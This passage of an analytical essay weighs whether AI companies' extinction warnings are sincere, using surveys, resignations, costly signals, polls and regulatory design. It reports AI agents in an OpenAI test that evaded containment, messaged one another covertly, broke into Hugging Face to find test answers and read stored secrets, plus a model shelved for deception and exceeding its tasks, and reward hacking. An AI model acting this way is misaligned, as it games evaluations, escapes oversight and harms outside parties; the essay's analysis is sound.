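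Casado's argument for waiting until there is more evidence, however, can be judged without knowing his motive. Casper and colleagues reply that some laws produce the missing evidence, and this reply would be just as strong if a professor with no investments had made the argument. Swoboda and colleagues took the same approach to the distraction argument, treating who made it as having "little or no relevance". Readers who distrust their paper because of one author's employer can likewise check its reasoning.

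Some accusers offer little except a motive. The investor Steve Eisman says in Asianet Newsable's *Google Brain Co-founder Calls AI Extinction Warnings ‘More Science Fiction Than Science’* that AI companies have no lasting advantage over competitors and are "trying to manufacture a crisis that will create regulation". That could explain why they would exaggerate, but it isn't evidence that they have. In the same article, the computer scientist Andrew Ng calls the warnings a "wave of PR" but also argues that safety work should concentrate on practical engineering problems such as better testing. His proposal would be worth considering even if every executive who signed the extinction statement was sincere.

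## Testing sincerity: earlier beliefs, disinterested witnesses and costly acts

In October 2026 the essayist Scott Alexander argued that anyone can check whether AI executives believe their own warnings, and that the theory of a corporate plot is clearly false. He gave three reasons: experts outside the companies are as worried as those inside, the executives gave the same warnings before they had companies, and such a plot would be stupid. Alexander has a side in the dispute, since in 2025 he helped Daniel Kokotajlo write *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario that can end with AI killing everyone, but most of his evidence is public.

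### What executives said before they had AI companies

Alexander dates Amodei's concern to 2013. On 27 October that year Amodei, then a biophysicist at Stanford, joined a long discussion with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky's nonprofit, which was trying to make superhuman AI safe. MIRI's summary (2014) lists him as one of three guests from the effective altruism movement. He seems to have come partly as a critic. In MIRI's transcript (2014), another guest, Holden Karnofsky, begins by saying that he, Amodei and the third guest often complained to one another about MIRI's strategy.

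The meeting shows that Amodei took the subject seriously when he had nothing to sell. It is weaker evidence that he already thought extinction likely, since people can argue about an institute's strategy without sharing all its fears. *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017) describes him, by then a researcher at OpenAI, as concerned about AI risk, although he thought the most valuable safety research would also help to solve present problems. In an interview with 80,000 Hours the same month, he hoped that the organisations building AI could be made to cooperate on safety as more of them joined in. OpenAI was a nonprofit without products at the time. His 2026 call for pacing has a lot in common with that hope, which counts against the view that he invented it to help a share sale.

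Musk told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in October 2014 that AI was probably "our biggest existential threat", and that he increasingly favoured some regulatory oversight. He had invested in two AI companies, DeepMind and Vicarious, so Alexander isn't quite right to say that Musk had no AI ventures then. Musk told CNBC in June 2014 that he had invested to keep an eye on the technology and wasn't looking for a return. In January 2015 he pledged $10 million for safety research.

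Altman wrote on his blog in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and soon afterwards he called for governments to regulate it. He announced OpenAI that December, but he had already emailed Musk in May to propose an AI project. He wrote that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so someone other than Google should do it first. Musk later alleged in a lawsuit that Altman had feigned concern about the danger to win his support. If so, even the blog post had an ulterior motive, though Altman would have had to start seeking Musk's support three months before he proposed the project.

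These records count against the idea that the executives made up the danger to burden rivals or sell shares, since in 2013 and 2014 neither Amodei nor Musk ran an AI company that had rivals. Amodei's record is the strongest evidence and Altman's the weakest. An early statement can show that a belief came before the money, but not that the belief is true or that the speaker hasn't exaggerated it since.

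### What AI researchers said in 2023

Alexander's claim about outside experts rests mainly on a survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at six leading AI venues the year before. They offered $50 and said only that the subject was the future of AI progress. About 18,500 addresses worked, and 2,778 people (15%) replied.

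Every respondent who finished got a general question about the long-run effects of AI that outperforms people at every task, and one of three questions about extinction.

| Estimated probability | Answers | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The long-run effects are "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI causes extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
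| Human inability to control AI causes this | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI causes this within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

Alexander wrote that more than half the researchers gave a probability of at least 10%, but only one of the four wordings of the question produced that result. He also mentions 1,580 researchers, 72% of whom wanted safety research to have more priority. The figure in the 2023 survey was 70%, so he may have been using a later round, held in 2024.

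The answers are rough. People asked about a catastrophe caused by losing control of AI gave a higher median probability than those asked about an AI catastrophe from any cause, although the first can't be more likely than the second. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported objections to the survey's framing, including from a respondent who regretted taking part. Grace and colleagues themselves warn that AI researchers are not expert forecasters. They cite a study in which the public's estimates of extinction risk differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked.

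The low response rate would matter a great deal if worried people were more willing to reply. This kind of self-selection can have a large effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put nearly the same question to people attending an event about AI risk at Harvard, and their average answer was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% in the 2023 survey. The paper suggests this was partly because the audience had chosen to come.

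AI Impacts, which ran the 2023 survey, kept the subject out of its invitation to avoid attracting mainly people with a passion for it. Its lead researcher reports in the organization's *FAQ* that the median risk estimate was still 5% among respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of superhuman machines. Overrepresentation of people with a passion for the subject therefore can't explain that figure, though it could have raised the share of respondents who gave at least 10%.

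The survey's funders also had ties to the industry. Grace and colleagues received money from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, both invested in Anthropic in 2021. AI Impacts replies that it has little reason to please any one donor because such work is easy to fund. A donor might influence which questions a survey includes, but could hardly influence the answers of 2,778 respondents.

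Researchers in industry and in universities gave the same median, 5%, which is the most relevant result for judging the companies. If people exaggerated the danger because they worked for companies that profit from alarm, the industry figure should be higher. The comparison is imperfect because "industry" includes many firms that would lose from strict rules, and few respondents can have worked at a frontier laboratory.

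Other answers are less helpful to Alexander. Of those asked, 55% said that people's concerns about AI risk were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research. When asked what pace of progress would make them most optimistic, 39% chose a faster pace and 35% a slower one. Many researchers evidently thought that AI had at least a small chance of ending in disaster and still didn't want to slow down. But they answered three years before Amodei's proposal and may have changed their minds.

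*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts least familiar with basic ideas in AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophic risk. Grace and colleagues found a similar pattern but point out two possible explanations. Thinking about a danger may improve people's estimates of it, or people who are already afraid may spend more time thinking about it.

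### Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on the kind of AI that companies now sell. Hinton and Bengio, but not LeCun, warn that AI could cause human extinction.

Alexander says that neither Hinton nor Bengio was connected to a major AI company, but Hinton had worked at Google for ten years. He left in May 2023, when he was 75 and already famous, so that he could speak freely. He had also invested in Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models and is unlikely to benefit from strict rules on them. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives Hinton's odds of a catastrophe as 10% to 20%, while Alexander gives 10% to 50%.

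Bengio is a professor in Montreal who could have earned far more at a company. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that aims to build safer AI and can probably raise money more easily when donors are worried about AI. This gives him a motive to warn of danger, though his warnings began two years earlier.

LeCun has the largest financial stake of the three, but people with no such stake share his doubts. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, had no AI company's interests to defend when she joined him in a public debate against Bengio in June 2023. Independent experts therefore disagree about the danger, and neither side can dismiss the other's views as financially motivated.

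### Would a plot be stupid?

Alexander's third reason is that such a plot would be a very bad idea for the companies. Events in 2026 gave him some support, since Anthropic had to suspend its best models in June and faced an antitrust suit in September. The industry also needs public permission to build. Lichtenberg cites polls in which at least 71% of Americans opposed a data centre in their area, and a count of at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in the first three months of 2026. Electricity bills probably contributed more to this opposition than fear of extinction did, but a company that needs public permission has little reason to frighten people further.

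This is the weakest part of his case. Companies often adopt strategies that backfire, and an executive in 2023 could not have foreseen most of these losses. The record since June is more telling, because by then executives could see that their warnings might lead to losses, and they kept warning anyway.

### How an act can reveal a belief

Speaking takes little effort whether or not the speaker is sincere, but some acts require sacrifice. The economist Michael Spence explained in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) how an act can distinguish two kinds of people.

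Suppose employers would pay able workers 2 and less able workers 1, but can't tell them apart. They offer the higher wage only to workers who complete a course of length *y*. Studying is harder for the less able, so taking the course is as bad for them as losing *y* in wages, but only half as bad for able workers. Completing it raises a worker's wage by 1, so it isn't worthwhile for the less able if *y* is more than 1, but it is worthwhile for the able if *y* is less than 2. Any course of length between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups, even if it teaches nothing.

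A warning about AI can work in the same way. Suppose an employee has to give up $2 million in shares to criticise a company in public, and the publicity is worth $500,000 in book sales and speaking fees. An employee who doesn't believe the warning would lose $1.5 million by speaking, but one who does might think the chance of preventing a disaster is worth much more than that. If the publicity were worth $3 million, both would speak, so speaking would not be evidence of belief.

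So even a large sacrifice is evidence of sincerity only if someone without the belief would have had reason, at the time, to expect a net loss from it. The table applies this test to some of the best-known cases.

| Act | Expected cost | Reasons to do it without the belief | Evidence of belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo refuses a non-disparagement clause (2024) | About $2 million in shares | Few | Strong |
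| Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic (2026) | Future pay and shares, perhaps worth millions | Publicity | Fairly strong |
| Jan Leike leaves OpenAI for Anthropic (2024) | Probably modest | A similar job at a growing rival | Weak |
| Anthropic keeps its first Claude model private (2022) | A chance to launch before competitors | Uncertain demand | Moderate |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (2026) | Several weeks of sales | The model was unreliable | Weak |
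| Anthropic and OpenAI admit outside evaluators (2026) | Risk of damaging reports | Reputation | Moderate |
| OpenAI postpones its share sale (2026) | Slower access to money | Hope of a better price | Weak |

### People who resigned

When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, the company required departing employees to promise never to criticise it or lose shares they had already earned. He refused, expecting to lose his shares, and he was little known, so he could not count on becoming famous. OpenAI dropped the rule after it became public that May and said it would not take the shares back.

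Such agreements also make a former employee's silence harder to interpret. Anthropic used similar ones with some departing staff before dropping them in July 2024. An employee who left either company before then and said nothing may have had no complaint, or may have signed one of these agreements.

Coxon's case is harder to judge. Alexander thinks he probably gave up millions, but employees usually keep the shares they have already earned, and no exact figure is public. Lichtenberg reports that Coxon's resignation post had more than 100 million views within days. Leike's post of May 2024 had 6.1 million, and one by Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026, had about 1 million. Those earlier posts gave Coxon no reason to expect so large an audience. The next person to resign could expect one, so a public resignation will now be weaker evidence of sincerity. Lichtenberg also points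 out that claims can spread because they are already spreading, so the size of Coxon's audience doesn't make him more credible than Sharma.

Some resignations led to good jobs. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, left the same month as Leike and founded Safe Superintelligence, which investors valued at $32 billion the following year. Both men may have been entirely sincere, but someone who cared only about money might have done the same.

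Employees who stay can also say things that are inconvenient for their employer. After Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads one of Anthropic's main safety teams, wrote that the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. This doesn't fit the theory that Anthropic markets AI as dangerous and itself as good at managing the danger. Anthropic probably didn't ask him to write it, since the company was about to sell shares.

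### What the companies gave up

Anthropic trained its first Claude model in the spring of 2022 and used it for research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and became a household name. In hindsight, the delay may have been the most expensive thing any AI company has done in the name of safety. But nobody knew at the time how popular chatbots would be, and Anthropic, which had no product to launch in 2022, could also have been waiting for ordinary business reasons.

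OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. Reuters reported on 28 September that the company had shelved it because it fell short in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. OpenAI gave up some sales by shelving the earlier model, but it also had a commercial reason to do so, since business customers wouldn't want an assistant that lies and exceeds its instructions. Withholding a model that customers loved and only a safety team objected to would be a better test of sincerity.

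Outside evaluators come closer to Spence's example, because a company with something to hide risks more by admitting them. In October Anthropic gave six METR staff members access similar to its employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire that let it redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. How much either arrangement reveals depends on how the companies use these rights. If an evaluator published something that hurt sales and the company hadn't tried to redact or delay it, that would be good evidence of sincerity. But admitting evaluators is a better sign that a company trusts its own safety practices than that it believes AI could kill everyone.

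Altman's decision to cancel OpenAI's share sale is weak evidence of his beliefs, because the hope of a higher price gave him another reason to wait. Pauses in development have also been short. Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic said they had halted work over safety concerns, then resumed it once they had new safeguards.

### Promises kept and broken

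Musk's record in 2023 shows the clearest mismatch between words and actions. In March he signed the open letter that asked laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. He had registered xAI in Nevada about two weeks earlier. A pause would have given a new company time to catch up, so he gave up nothing by signing and might have benefited. He said later that he had expected the letter to be futile and wanted his view on the record. This may be true, since he had been saying similar things for nine years, but his signature isn't evidence of it.

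Musk changed his position again in September 2026. He first called Coxon's resignation part of a "psy op", then took credit for his own warnings about AI and more or less agreed that the chance of extinction was one in ten (Legum, 2026, *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*).

Anthropic's promises are more detailed, so outsiders can check them more easily. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 tied stronger safeguards to more capable models. The company promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause training, and to work out how it would recognise the next level of danger before training models at the current one. It had removed both promises by October 2024. In May 2025, days before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard the model would have to meet, so that it no longer required protection against theft by some employees. In February 2026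 it dropped its promise to stop training more capable models if it could not guarantee adequate safeguards in advance.

Anthropic had said from the start that it would revise the policy, and it kept part of it, releasing Opus 4 with the stricter protections even though it wasn't sure the model was dangerous enough to need them. But it weakened several promises just as they were about to become expensive. Promises that a company can rewrite whenever it likes are little evidence of its sincerity.

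A similar dispute concerns whether Anthropic ever promised not to push the frontier forward. Moskovitz and the writer Gwern Branwen both said they had got the impression from talking to Amodei that it would not. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which by the company's own account did push the frontier forward. Some employees said that holding back had been a strategy at the time and never a commitment.

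In July 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to a new team, led by Sutskever and Leike, that would work on controlling superintelligent AI. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team never received anything close to that, and OpenAI disbanded it the same month. The pledge would have been a costly signal if OpenAI had kept it.

Legum raises a similar objection to the September 2026 proposals. He calls Amodei's solutions "relatively toothless" and sees no real sign that Anthropic is holding back its own models. Anthropic did admit evaluators a month later, which partly answers the objection. But it released a new flagship model, Claude Fable 5.2, on 9 November, eight weeks after Amodei asked the industry to slow down. The speed limits, the demanding part of his plan, would begin only when others agreed to them, so supporting them until then requires little sacrifice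 from him.

### "If we stop, others won't"

The companies answer that a laboratory that stops alone makes nobody safer. When Anthropic dropped its promise in February, Jared Kaplan told Time magazine that the company wouldn't help anyone by stopping training models while competitors raced ahead. Axios makes the same point about both companies and countries. The argument is reasonable and follows from the prisoner's dilemma. It also means that a sincere company and a cynical one would both keep racing, so an observer can't judge a company's sincerity just from the fact that it keeps racing.

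Other evidence could help show whether a company is sincere. A company that is well ahead can slow down a little without losing its lead. If Anthropic or OpenAI had a six-month lead and spent none of it on safety, competition would not explain why. A sincere company could also publish the exact terms on which it would stop, such as which rivals would have to stop too and how it would check on them. If those rivals agreed, the company would be embarrassed to refuse. Private documents would also help, because people don't write them for the public. Musk's lawsuit revealed Altman's 2015 email, and the subscribers' antitrust case could reveal messages from 2026.

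Another test is how a company divides its research budget, since it can spend more on safety without stopping AI development. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024. The largest group, 31 papers, was about making better use of human feedback, which also makes chatbots more useful to customers. The paper identified three areas in which companies had published little and had weak commercial reasons to do more: building simple examples of deceptive AI for study, designing systems that are safe from the start, and preventing harm from interactions between AI systems. The first two areas had three papers between them, and the third had none.

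Two years later a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The count suggests that in those years commercial usefulness influenced which dangers the companies studied most. However, the companies may have done relevant work that they didn't publish, and Anthropic has since released several studies of deceptive models.

### Sincere people with something to gain

Founding an AI company is poor evidence that someone doesn't fear AI. Delaney and colleagues note that reducing large-scale risks was an important motive in the founding of all three leading laboratories. Altman's reasoning, in his email to Musk, was that if someone is going to build a dangerous technology anyway, it should be the right people. A person who found the danger absurd would not have needed this argument. But the argument is also very convenient, because it lets founders get rich doing what they believe is their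 duty. Delaney and colleagues also warned in 2024 that the companies might become more driven by profit as the stakes grew.

An experiment shows how self-interest can change an honest opinion. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of people the same evidence from a real lawsuit over a motorcycle accident. One person in each pair played the plaintiff and the other the defendant. They predicted how much the judge would award, up to $100,000, with a small bonus for accuracy, and then tried to settle. When people knew their roles before reading the evidence, the plaintiffs' predictions were about $18,500 higher than the defendants', and 72% of the pairs settled. When they learned their roles only afterwards, the gap was about $7,000, and 94% settled.

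The participants in the experiment were paid to predict correctly, so they had no reason to lie about their predictions, but they read the evidence differently because they knew which side they were on. This is a good reason to give weight to what people believed before they had a stake, as Alexander does. But this test applies to each belief separately. Amodei was thinking about the dangers of AI in 2013, before he could profit from them. He concluded that Anthropic should help build the most powerful systems, and that its safety practices should become law, after he had a company that would benefit.

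## What the accusation does to calls for restraint

Critics first accused companies of self-interest, but people with no AI model to sell now face the same charge. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the industry of gambling with people's lives, a commentary in The Daily Wire, a conservative news site, called the episode an "op" that would help Anthropic get its rivals regulated.

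### How the charge spreads

The commentary pointed out that Coxon had worked at Anthropic for five months at most and might still own shares in OpenAI. Officers of three campaign groups had shared his post within 15 minutes. All three groups or their affiliates had received money from Jaan Tallinn, an early Anthropic investor: more than $2.5 million for the AI Futures Project since 2024, $2 million for the AI Policy Institute and $516,000 for Encode AI. The Daily Wire concluded that Coxon had coordinated his announcement with people financially tied to Anthropic.

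Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, said in the Associated Press article carried by the Los Angeles Times that he had counselled Coxon before the resignation. This is a little awkward for Coxon, who told Fox News that he had not coordinated it with any third party. But the money is poor evidence that Anthropic was behind it. Tallinn was already paying for work on catastrophic risk in 2012, nine years before he invested in Anthropic. Kokotajlo also accuses the company of wasting the political will to act, and Coxon wanted a pause that would have stopped Anthropic from improving its models.

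The Daily Wire also said the plot was more plausible because Anthropic employees had publicly agreed with Coxon. But employees who sincerely fear AI would have agreed with him too, so their agreement is weak evidence of a plot.

Links like these are easy to find because few people work on AI safety, and they share donors, friends and former employers. Karpf cites the blogger SE Gyges, who argues that METR is not meaningfully independent of Anthropic. A critic could use the same method to connect almost any specialist in catastrophic risk to a company in two or three steps. Some of those connections matter, but if critics count them all, almost no specialist will qualify as independent.

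That would be a serious mistake. In the earlier example, warnings from a disinterested professor and a company together raise a listener's estimate from 10% to 60%. If the listener discounts the professor's warning as heavily as the company's, the two warnings raise the estimate to only 20%.

### Distrust of companies and support for rules

The public still distinguishes between AI companies and independent experts. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and only 3% had a lot. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) let people choose up to three bodies they would trust to regulate AI. Experts outside government and industry were chosen by 48%, and AI companies by 21%. Washington AI Network's *New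 Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reports that in June, 54% trusted independent scientists at least somewhat to make decisions about AI, while 34% did not trust the companies' chief executives at all.

Scientists may not keep this advantage. An October 2025 survey from the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that AI was not yet a polarised issue, but that Democrats and Republicans differed over whether scientists keep the public's interests in mind. A survey the same month by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a pause, found that one in five people trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety.

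Distrust of the companies has not led most people to reject restraint. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and 86% wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Since 74% distrusted the companies' leaders, at least 60% of respondents must have both distrusted the leaders and supported the standards. These views are consistent, because someone who suspects that executives are dishonest has an extra reason to want the companies inspected.

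Other polls have found similar views. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compared five national polls from 2026 and found that between 55% and 77% of respondents thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down. A September Reuters/Ipsos poll, reported in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, is especially relevant because 69% of respondents had followed the news that companies were calling for a slowdown. In that poll, 55% considered slowing down a good thing and 13% considered it a bad thing.

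The pollsters asked whom people trust, but not whether people think the warnings are sincere. They also didn't compare people who had heard the accusation with people who hadn't, so nobody can say how much of the distrust the accusation caused. Americans had other reasons for distrust, including job losses and data centres, and they distrust the government as well as the companies. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) describes a Pew survey in which 67% lacked confidence in the government to regulate AI, compared with 59% who distrusted companies.

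Almost one in four people in Britain told the polling firm Opinium that they had stopped using AI or were using it less because of the warnings, according to LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*. People often misreport their own habits, and business customers may react differently, but the result is some evidence against the claim that the warnings help sell AI.

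### What happens when people learn of an interest

Experiments in other fields suggest that the accusation might make warnings less persuasive. In 1966 the psychologists Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams showed people a statement about the powers of prosecutors, supposedly from a convicted criminal. The statement persuaded readers more when the criminal argued for stronger prosecutors, against his own interest. An AI executive who says that his product might kill everyone also seems to be arguing against his own interest. A critic who reveals that the executive profits from the warning removes this persuasive advantage.

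Readers can also discount evidence too much because of who paid for it. For *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues sent 503 American doctors summaries of invented drug trials, varying the trials' quality and source of funding, and 269 replied. The odds that doctors would be willing to prescribe a drug were about half as high when a drug company had funded the trial as when the government had. The drop was similar for good and bad trials, although the doctors could see how well each one was designed.

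Disclosure can also affect the speaker. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005) had advisers help other people guess the value of coins in a jar. Advisers who earned more when the guess was accurate suggested about $16 on average, and those who earned more when it was high suggested about $20. Advisers who were paid for high guesses and had to disclose this suggested about $24, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning or expected listeners to discount what they said. Listeners did discount the advice, but not enough to offset the bias.

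There seems to be no published experiment that gives people a warning about AI and then tells some of them what the speaker stands to gain. Such a study would be cheap to run. The speakers should include a company executive, a former employee and a professor, mainly to test whether an accusation against the executive also makes people doubt the professor.

### Lawmakers' reasons

The warnings persuaded some politicians, or at least prompted them to speak. The Daily Wire cites a count of two governors, seven senators and 13 representatives who responded to Coxon's post by calling for AI regulation, only three of them Republicans. Senator Bernie Sanders wrote that "the very people building this technology admit" the danger. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that even Ted Cruz, a Republican senator who badly wants to beat China at AI, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and wanted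 guardrails.

Others based their case for restraint on incidents. On 23 July, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act and cited the Hugging Face break-in as an example of what it should prevent. A bill justified by an incident is harder to dismiss as corporate fear-mongering, because its supporters don't need to believe any executive's warnings.

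President Trump's main stated reason for refusing a slowdown was that the United States was ahead of China and had to stay there. That reason would be just as strong if every AI executive were sincere. David Sacks used the charge of self-interest more directly when he blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex". We can't tell from public remarks what changed a legislator's vote, and no study seems to have asked legislators how much the accusation influenced them.

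Someone can accept the whole accusation and still want limits on AI. The Daily Wire did, arguing that people should take the dangers seriously whatever the motives of those who warn of them, and that Congress should impose some controls.

### The boy who cried wolf

In Aesop's fable, a shepherd boy raises so many false alarms that nobody comes when a wolf attacks his sheep. Critics use the story to argue that people who have been wrong about AI before no longer deserve attention.

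False alarms can do damage. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared parts of the United States where different shares of tornado warnings had proved false. Where that share was one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between areas, tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people, presumably because fewer took shelter. This is a good reason to track how often warnings prove false, but the tornadoes were no weaker where people had learned to ignore the warnings.

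AI predictions have a mixed record. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton predicted that within about five years radiologists would no longer be reading scans. Ten years later there were more radiologists than ever. He was nearly right about the technology, since programs did become very good at reading scans. But Hinton has said that he misunderstood what radiologists do all day, and that cheaper scans led hospitals to do more of them. His forecast was about jobs, not catastrophe, but it is a reason to be cautious about the dates he predicts.

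OpenAI warned in 2019 that people would use GPT-2 to mass-produce fake news, but that also did not happen in the months that followed. The company's caution may have helped prevent it, a possibility that often makes it hard to judge whether a warning was right.

A less famous warning from 2016 has held up much better. In June of that year, Dario Amodei and several colleagues argued in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that AI systems would have more opportunities to cheat, which researchers call reward hacking, as they became more complex and had more strategies to choose from. The paper gave no date for this. In December, when OpenAI had nothing to sell, Amodei and Jack Clark, who both worked there, described an example. A program that was supposed to win a boat race in a video game learned to go round in circles hitting the same targets, because this earned more points than finishing.

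In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. AI agents stuck on these tasks had found a way to leave one another messages and reach the internet, both of which OpenAI had tried to prevent, and they broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems. Many agents already had the answer and gained nothing by continuing, but they carried on because they had misjudged how OpenAI would grade the test.

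The basic facts don't depend on OpenAI's word. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that the company had detected the intrusion itself and that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried it out. OpenAI revealed five days later that the agents were its own.

The incident supports the warning that more capable systems will cheat in more dangerous ways, and shows that they can sometimes get past the barriers meant to contain them. It is much weaker evidence that AI will try to kill people. The agents were trying to get test answers, OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards for the test, and the damage was limited. The Daily Wire also makes the fair point that much critical infrastructure, such as the control systems of nuclear plants, is not connected to the internet.

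In September 2026, Amodei predicted that a swarm of agents could take over the internet within six to 12 months, that is, by some point between March and September 2027. The prediction will still be hard to judge at that point, because he was describing what agents with the same faults could do, and developers may have corrected those faults by then.

Predictions of extinction are even harder to test. Suppose an alarmed forecaster puts the chance of extinction by 2036 at 10%, and a sceptic puts it at zero. If humanity survives, the likelihood ratio will favour the sceptic by only about 1.1 (100% to 90%), so we would learn very little about who had the better judgement. If humanity doesn't survive, nobody will be left to compare the forecasts. Smaller predictions with earlier dates are therefore the best way to test people who warn of catastrophe. A fair test would list every such prediction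 by a chosen group of people before checking any of them, since anyone can pick a few examples that make the group look wise or foolish.

### Why sincerity doesn't settle who decides

Karpf believes Amodei has a conscience and means what he writes, though he doesn't believe the same of Sam Altman or Elon Musk. He still thinks it would be a mistake to let Amodei, or the AI industry, set the pace of AI development. Companies tend to compromise on good intentions that get in the way of business, and Karpf expects Anthropic to revise its proposals when that happens. Anthropic has weakened safety promises shortly before they became expensive, which is some evidence for his view. A sincere executive can also be wrong, or lose his job to someone less sincere.

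Karpf compares company-based evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books while earning large fees from the energy company, which collapsed in 2001. He expects evaluators to end up applying for jobs at the companies they inspect, and he would rather rely on government enforcement. He cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who argues that the agency could do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm.

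Karpf goes too far when he writes that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself, since Amodei had asked governments to require outside evaluators. But Karpf's main argument doesn't depend on that claim. People who trust Amodei can accept the argument without calling him a liar, and Sacks could use it to oppose a rule Anthropic had written and wouldn't have to prove anything about Anthropic's motives.

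### Rules that work whatever the motive

If legislators can't be sure why companies are asking for safety rules, they can choose rules that would be useful whatever the motive. The table lists six such rules and the form of capture each would block.

| Rule | What it blocks | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Companies neither pay nor censor their evaluators | Influence over inspectors | A levy or taxes, and more people with access to secrets |
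| Thresholds bind the proposer first | Barriers that keep out new firms | A small but reckless developer may escape |
| The public pays for outside expertise | Dependence on companies for information and research | High salaries and computing bills |
| Speakers disclose their interests | Hidden influence through academics, campaigners and the press | Readers may discount sound work |
| Rules have expiry dates | Favourable rules that outlive their purpose | Protection may lapse |
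| A competition authority reviews rules and agreements | Collusion and raising rivals' costs | Delay |

The best evidence for changing how evaluators are paid comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) tried a different system at about half of 473 plants, assigning auditors at random, paying them a fixed fee from a central fund, and having some of their readings checked. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the legal standard, and the plants went on to pollute less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the change in pay.

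A similar fund for AI would not need to be large. Karpf mentions seeing Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. A levy of 0.1% on Anthropic's sales, at their April 2026 rate of $30 billion a year, would pay 75 evaluators that salary. But the companies shouldn't be able to choose who collects the levy. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide moved to a federal supervisor that was funded by fees from the firms it oversaw and had a reputation for leniency. Congress abolished that supervisor after the financial crisis.

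Evaluators also need to decide what they examine. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another independent group, to study only the events of 7 to 13 July. Many of the most important events happened that week. But by OpenAI's own timeline, an agent left the first message for others on 12 May and the agents were still active on 19 July, so the outside review covered seven days out of 69. By restricting what evaluators study, a company can hide a good deal without censoring their report, even under agreements like the current ones, which limit its power to make cuts.

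Legislators could make a rule bind its proposer first by regulating large companies instead of large models, an approach that *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) defends. If Anthropic asked for compulsory testing, for example, the law could apply at once to companies of its size and to smaller ones only when they reached that size. Anthropic would then pay for testing before its smaller challengers did. But a small company might train a dangerous model cheaply, so the law would also need to cover any model that shows specific dangerous abilities in tests, whatever the size of its developer.

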